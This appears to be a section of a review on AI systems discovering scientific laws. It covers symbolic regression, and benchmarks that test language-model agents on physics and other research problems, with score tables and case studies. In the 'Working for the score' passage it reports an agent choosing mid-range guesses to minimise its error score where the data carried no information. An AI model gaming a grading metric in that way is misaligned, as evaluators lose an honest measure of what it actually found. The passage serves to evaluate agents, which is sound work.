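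- The uncertainty principle leaves no exact position to record, only distributions and certain allowed values.
- Quantum theory is nonlocal, so measurements made in one place cannot provide complete information about the system.

Jian concludes that a program would need a different way to represent knowledge and different rules for plausible reasoning. It would also have to construct a continuous law from separate "in" and "out" states, and Jian asks whether that law would be unique.

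Measuring particles at only one time may not reveal how fast their spin direction turns. If the direction has turned by 90 degrees one second after preparation, it could have turned at 90 degrees per second, or at 450 degrees per second and made an extra full circle. Measuring more particles after one second would not distinguish these rates, but measuring after half a second would, because the direction would have turned by 45 degrees at the slower rate and 225 degrees at the faster one.

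### Better search or new ideas

Some of these difficulties are problems of search and computing. Symmetry can shorten a list of candidate terms, and the weak form can reduce the effect of noise. Li and colleagues found that their network became less accurate over longer distances in the spin case, and they suggest training on shorter pieces in parallel. They also say that training takes a lot of computation because of the numerical solver, which limits the method to fairly small systems. Laws for materials with a grain need a richer mathematical language, but engineers already have one that could be added to GraphED. The problems with viscosity in the middle of the channel and with the two rubber terms in pure shear instead require another measurement.

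A missing variable is harder to supply. Reinbold and colleagues write that no purely data-driven method can identify all the fields needed to describe a system. But they point out that data can show that something is missing, as when no combination of velocity terms balances their equation. A standard theorem splits the remainder into the gradient of one field and a circulating part that comes from another, so the data alone could have suggested adding two fields. The researchers used their knowledge of fluids to interpret these fields as pressure and a driving force.

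Quantum theory requires a larger step, because probabilities do not combine in the ordinary way. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two paths, and the probability is 0.25 when either path is open alone. With both open, adding the probabilities gives 0.5, but the actual probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Quantum theory assigns each path an amplitude, here of size 0.5, and adds the amplitudes before squaring to get the probability. If the amplitudes have the same sign, the probability is 1, and if they have opposite signs, it is 0.

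A symbolic regression program could fit this result for one device if its table had a column for the difference in path length. In AI-Newton's terms, that would be a specific law. To find the general law, the program would have to store amplitude as a concept and reuse it in other experiments, although no instrument measures amplitude directly. AI-Newton did something comparable with mass, which it could define by how far a ball stretches a spring. Its language has no corresponding way to define an amplitude, and searching that language faster would not provide one.

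## Language models tested on current research problems

DiscoverPhysics and MechBench test whether agents can find answers that the designers know and have hidden. In current research nobody has the full answer, so graders have to compare an agent's work with the best that people have published so far. Two benchmarks from September and October 2026 do this. A third generates its data from mechanisms in published papers, so its designers know the answers.

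### Competing with published formulas

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* presents SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems that draws on 381 papers in six disciplines. The topics include gravity at the Earth's surface, atmospheric carbon dioxide, chiller efficiency and international trade. A "law" here is often a formula that works well in one field rather than a principle as broad as Newton's laws.

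In the first of the benchmark's two settings, the agent receives data from the original research and looks for a formula. The held-out data often come from outside the range of the training data, or from materials that the agent has not seen. The best published formula serves as the yardstick. For three of the four error measures, the score is

fit score = 1 − ½ × (error of the agent's formula / error of the best published formula)

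and negative results count as zero. An agent that matches the published formula scores 0.5. Halving the error earns 0.75 and doubling it earns nothing.

In the second setting, a simulator follows a newly altered version of a published formula. In one case, the designers added a term for energy lost along the way to a formula for how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground. The agent starts with no data and chooses which inputs to test. The noise is more realistic than in most simulations because the designers fitted the altered law to real data and reused the leftover errors, scaled down where necessary to at most a third of the variation that the law produces. However, they first removed any trends from those errors, which would also remove many systematic ones. An agent scores 1 for the complete altered law, 0.5 for the published formula without the alteration, and 0.25 for the relevant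 variables or the general trend.

| Model | Fit to real data | Scientific validity | Hidden structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4% | 78.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |

GPT-6's average fit score of 51.3% means that it did roughly as well as the best published formulas overall, ahead on some problems and behind on others. It does not mean that GPT-6 found half the laws. On a single problem, a score of 51.3% would mean an error about 3% smaller than that of the best published formula. The average is impressive for an agent limited to 30 turns per problem. It is hard to say how much room for improvement remains, because a score of 100% would require predictions with no error. If most of the published formula's error is measurement noise, even the true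 law would score only slightly above 50%.

The 72.5% score for hidden structure overstates how much was discovered, because an agent gets half marks for finding the formula already in the literature. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law on 42% of the problems, the highest rate of the 14 models. One problem altered the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All 14 models found the published form, but none found the complete altered form.

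### Good fits from bad formulas

The validity score is the share of checklist items that a formula satisfies. The designers took these items from the source papers. For example, a formula might have to stay positive or approach a known limit. A formula scores zero if it contains a lookup table or too many fitted constants.

One problem concerned how readily gold captures neutrons of different energies. The capture rate has a sharp peak, called a resonance. Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model, 0.73, with a formula that added a second resonance near 47 electronvolts, where the data had no peak. The extra peak's long tails may have brought the curve closer to the measurements at other energies. The formula satisfied two of the five items on the checklist and failed the check for hidden constants, so its validity score was zero.

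On a problem about how the proton's electric charge is distributed, the validity checklist ruled out absurd formulas but could not identify the right one among the sensible ones. The agents had 37 measurements, at values of the input up to 1.83, and had to predict the output at values from 2.07 to 5.85. Eight of the 14 models scored zero for fit, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores. GPT-5.4-mini tried six kinds of formula, which fitted the training data about equally well but gave predictions ranging from 0.09 to 1.02 at 5.85. It chose a smooth, steadily falling curve that satisfied the whole checklist. Its error was about 13% larger than that of the best published formula, which was the third-best result among the 14 models.

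Across the benchmark, accuracy and validity scores were almost unrelated. When two models submitted formulas of different accuracy for the same problem, the more accurate formula also had the higher validity score only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half.

### Remembered laws and discarded laws

To test how many of the published formulas the models could recall, the researchers asked for each one without supplying any data. They gave only the names, descriptions, units and typical ranges of the variables. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of a model's five answers matched it. All 14 models recalled the same 11 of the 118 formulas, and 46 were recalled by none. GPT-6 recalled 33.9% of the formulas, compared with 76.0% of the textbook equations that AI Feynman's developers had used.

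Models clearly beat the published formula on 36% of the problems where no model had recalled it, but on only 12% of those where every model had. This suggests that the improvements came from the data, but it may also be because famous formulas are hard to beat. The test probably underestimates the influence of memory, because data can also prompt a model to recall a formula.

The researchers also scored the formulas that the agents had tried along the way on the 66 problems that needed only one set of constants. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored an average of 14 percentage points higher on fit than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the agents could not see the held-out data used to identify the best formula. But a second test showed poor choices that the lack of this data cannot fully explain. GPT-5.4-mini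 attempted each problem 20 times and then picked the answer it judged best from each group of five. In 60% of cases, another answer in the group was at least as good as the one it picked on both fit and validity, and better on one of them.

GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake with a simulated record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It fitted an exponential curve, which was the correct kind of law, but then submitted a quadratic. The quadratic followed the data but earned only 0.25 for structure. On the real record, it submitted a cubic trend with three seasonal terms, which beat a 12-constant reference formula from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

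### Accurate predictions with few insights

SciLaws-Bench gives agents the variables to relate and accepts only formulas as answers. *EurekaBench*, from October 2026, is closer to a research project. Its 26 problems, which scientists have only partly solved, come from neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. Each begins with an observation that puzzled experts. In one plasma problem, for example, different models of heat transport predict very different power outputs for the same fusion reactor.

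The agent runs experiments, usually in a simulator, and submits an explanation, a predictive program, and a log of its work. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then judge the explanation against 306 insight questions written with experts in each field. Each question tests whether the proposed mechanism can explain or establish something further. A judge may run its own experiments but must not change the mechanism.

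| Source of the mechanism | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems with a failed constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published human work | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |

Averaged over all the problems, no agent predicted better than the human scientists, although the paper's abstract describes agents as surpassing them. The two best agents came within 1.4 percentage points of the scientists in prediction, but their insight scores were much further behind. Prediction accuracy was also a poor guide to insight. When two agents differed on both scores for the same problem, the more accurate one had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

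The constraint tests are supposed to be the easy part. Each one states something specialists take for granted, and an agent only has to avoid contradicting it. Every agent except GPT-6 Astra still failed on more than half the problems, under a strict rule that counts one violation found by either judge as a failure. Experts would be unlikely to choose a test that contradicted their field's own published mechanism, which makes the perfect human record less remarkable. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's ten failures are a serious weakness. A scientist would have to check any of these mechanisms for elementary errors before using it.

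### The flow of an Antarctic ice shelf

An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet, and it spreads slowly under its own weight. Its flow law relates the stress in the ice to how fast the ice deforms. This is a constitutive law, like the laws for rubber in the previous section, and again nobody can measure the stress at every point. The problem comes from work that Wang, Lai, Prior and Cowen-Breen published in *Science* in 2025. Lai also co-authored the benchmark.

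The agent writes its own simulation of the ice shelf. The equations conserve mass and treat the ice as moving at the same horizontal velocity from top to bottom. The agent can change the flow law, the shape of the shelf and the conditions at its edges, then calculate the resulting velocity and thickness.

An agent could make a simulation reproduce a map of ice velocities by adjusting the viscosity, or resistance to flow, of each patch of ice separately. The simulation might then predict the velocity at other points on the same shelf very well. It could fail a constraint test if some of the viscosities were negative, because the ice would then assist the flow it should resist. With only positive values it might pass, but those values would still not explain why viscosity differs from place to place.

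The nine insight questions for this problem are about such explanations: why squeezed ice behaves differently from stretched ice, how much harder the ice is to deform in some directions than in others, and what measurements are needed to work out its viscosity. If two ice shelves spread freely at the same rate but one is twice as thick, the thicker shelf is under about twice the stress, so its ice must be about twice as viscous. Velocity measurements alone would not reveal this difference, just as the recording of the ball on the spring was not enough to separate stiffness from mass.

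Claude Fable 5.1 did some careful work on this problem, according to its log. It compared a law with equal resistance in all directions with laws in which resistance depends on direction. One of the direction-dependent laws trained badly, with an error of 0.0035 compared with 0.00017 for the equal-resistance law. The agent traced the high error to places where the ice barely moves and the direction of flow is almost meaningless, rather than treating it as evidence against the law. It changed the equations in those places, and training then proceeded normally. It rejected another fix that worked equally well in a short test because that fix would have silently dropped terms from the equations. But the benchmark's researchers print this log entry as an example of an unclear explanation. It contains so many variable names and programming details that a glaciologist would struggle to follow the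 reasoning.

### Working for the score

Experts who read the agents' logs found that the agents often treated discovery as an optimization task. In the other geophysics problem, an agent receives a noisy record of a stream's flow and has to estimate 15 properties of the surrounding land, such as how quickly its snow melts. Claude Fable 5.1 worked out that the flow usually determines nine of them closely and some others only in certain weather. For instance, a record from a period without snow cannot show how snow holds water. It also noticed that the score was the absolute error in each property, so when the record could not determine a property, it chose a value near the middle of the allowed range, which is the best guess for the score but provides no information about the land.

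The researchers use this problem as an example of the agent optimizing rather than discovering, but they also list its account of which properties can be determined among its informative observations. The second judgement seems fairer to that account, because it is useful to know what cannot be determined from a recording, and most of the equation finders in the earlier sections do not indicate this.

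In the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that one result was an artefact of a numerical setting but did not change the setting to check. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, ran an excellent control on a model that predicts how the brain responds to sound. It gave the model two recordings whose first 25 seconds were identical and found that the predicted responses differed within the first 10 seconds. The model was therefore using later sound to predict earlier responses, and GPT-6 Astra correctly warned that this was not evidence that a real brain anticipates sound.

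When the researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance, the contribution of insight to its overall score rose by 32.5 percentage points on a neuroscience problem and by 15.8 on the fusion problem. The agent can evidently answer many such questions when asked, but scientists facing a new phenomenon also have to think of the questions.

### Explaining data from a hidden process

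MechHypoBench, the benchmark in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, uses a narrower test than an insight question, which allows a judge some discretion. Its designers took mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields and turned each into equations. They took the conditions from an unrelated real dataset, used the equations to calculate what would happen under those conditions, and added noise. The data therefore have the uneven sampling of real research, but the responses are simulated. They also replaced words that might reveal the original subject.

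In a chemical example, the conditions might be the concentration of a reactant, the state of a catalyst's surface, the catalyst's earlier treatment and the stage of the reaction. The agent has 30 minutes to study the data and write a hypothesis in ordinary language. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only that hypothesis and predicts whether the response would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The hypothesis is good if these predictions agree with the equations.

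The benchmark has 300 tasks. On the 180 hard ones, a simple method that considers each condition separately gets at least six of ten comparisons wrong, because the effect of one condition depends on the others.

| What the second model read | Correct on easy tasks | Correct on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
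| Best agent's hypothesis (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Hypothesis from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| A mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

On the hard tasks, the best agent scored 32 percentage points below the verbal description, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower than a mechanism that did not belong to the task. These low scores are partly due to missing answers. Depending on the agent, 11 to 86 of the 300 runs produced no valid hypothesis, and the researchers scored these runs as if the second model had read nothing. The mismatched mechanisms also led to more confident mistakes, which a separate measure penalized heavily.

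On a subset of 40 tasks, the researchers gave two of the agents summaries of how the response varied across conditions. The summaries contained no new data, but both agents improved by 10 points. The agents had therefore been overlooking patterns in the data they already had. They still scored below the true mechanisms, so finding the patterns was only part of the difficulty.

### Are the agents' scores too high or too low?

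The agents' insight scores in *EurekaBench* may be too high, because experts who reviewed some of the submissions thought that certain verdicts were too generous. A fusion scientist preferred Claude Fable 5.1's work on the reactor to the other submissions, but judged it closer to a master's student's work than to a researcher's. The judges could also use the simulator to work out a mechanism's consequences themselves. When they gave credit only for insights that the agent had stated and tested itself, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. The fixed list of questions can instead make scores too low, since an agent earns nothing for a valuable insight that the experts did not anticipate.

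SciLaws-Bench provides better evidence that its judge is reliable. Five experts independently graded samples of the same work, and the judge agreed with their majority on 92% of checklist items. When grading hidden structure, the judge was within one grade of the experts' verdict 98.5% of the time.

Limits on time and computing probably make the scores too low. Agents had four hours and one high-end graphics processor for each problem in *EurekaBench*, and SciLaws-Bench ran the models at a medium reasoning setting. But more time might not help much. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among 20 attempts instead of 5, its scores for fit and validity each rose by less than 2 points. The time limit also doesn't explain the gap in insight well, because the best agents nearly matched the human predictions under the same limit.

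The human scores come from work that took far longer than four hours. No scientist attempted the problems under the agents' conditions, and the experts based many of the insight questions on findings from the published work. The human score of 69.7% therefore partly measures how well that work answers questions derived from it. This makes the gap look larger than it would if the agents were compared with a scientist new to the problem. Such comparisons are rare. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods, also has no human attempts at the same tasks, which it acknowledges would be the most direct measure of difficulty.

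The benchmark blocked access to the source papers on the web, but a model may already have been trained on them, which would make the agents' scores too high. To measure how much the age of a law matters, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, gave nine language models four observations of each system and asked for the exact formula. The models succeeded on 58.6% of historical laws but only 21.3% of laws from papers published between April and September 2026.

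Most of the models' successes on historical laws probably relied on memory. When the researchers altered the laws, the models recovered none of the historical ones and 8.9% of the recent ones. If the historical laws were easier to infer from data because they were simpler, their altered versions should have been easier too. Four observations are also very little evidence for an exact formula. Several of the studies behind *EurekaBench*, including the one on ice shelves, appeared in 2025 or earlier, so a model released in 2026 could have learned their conclusions.
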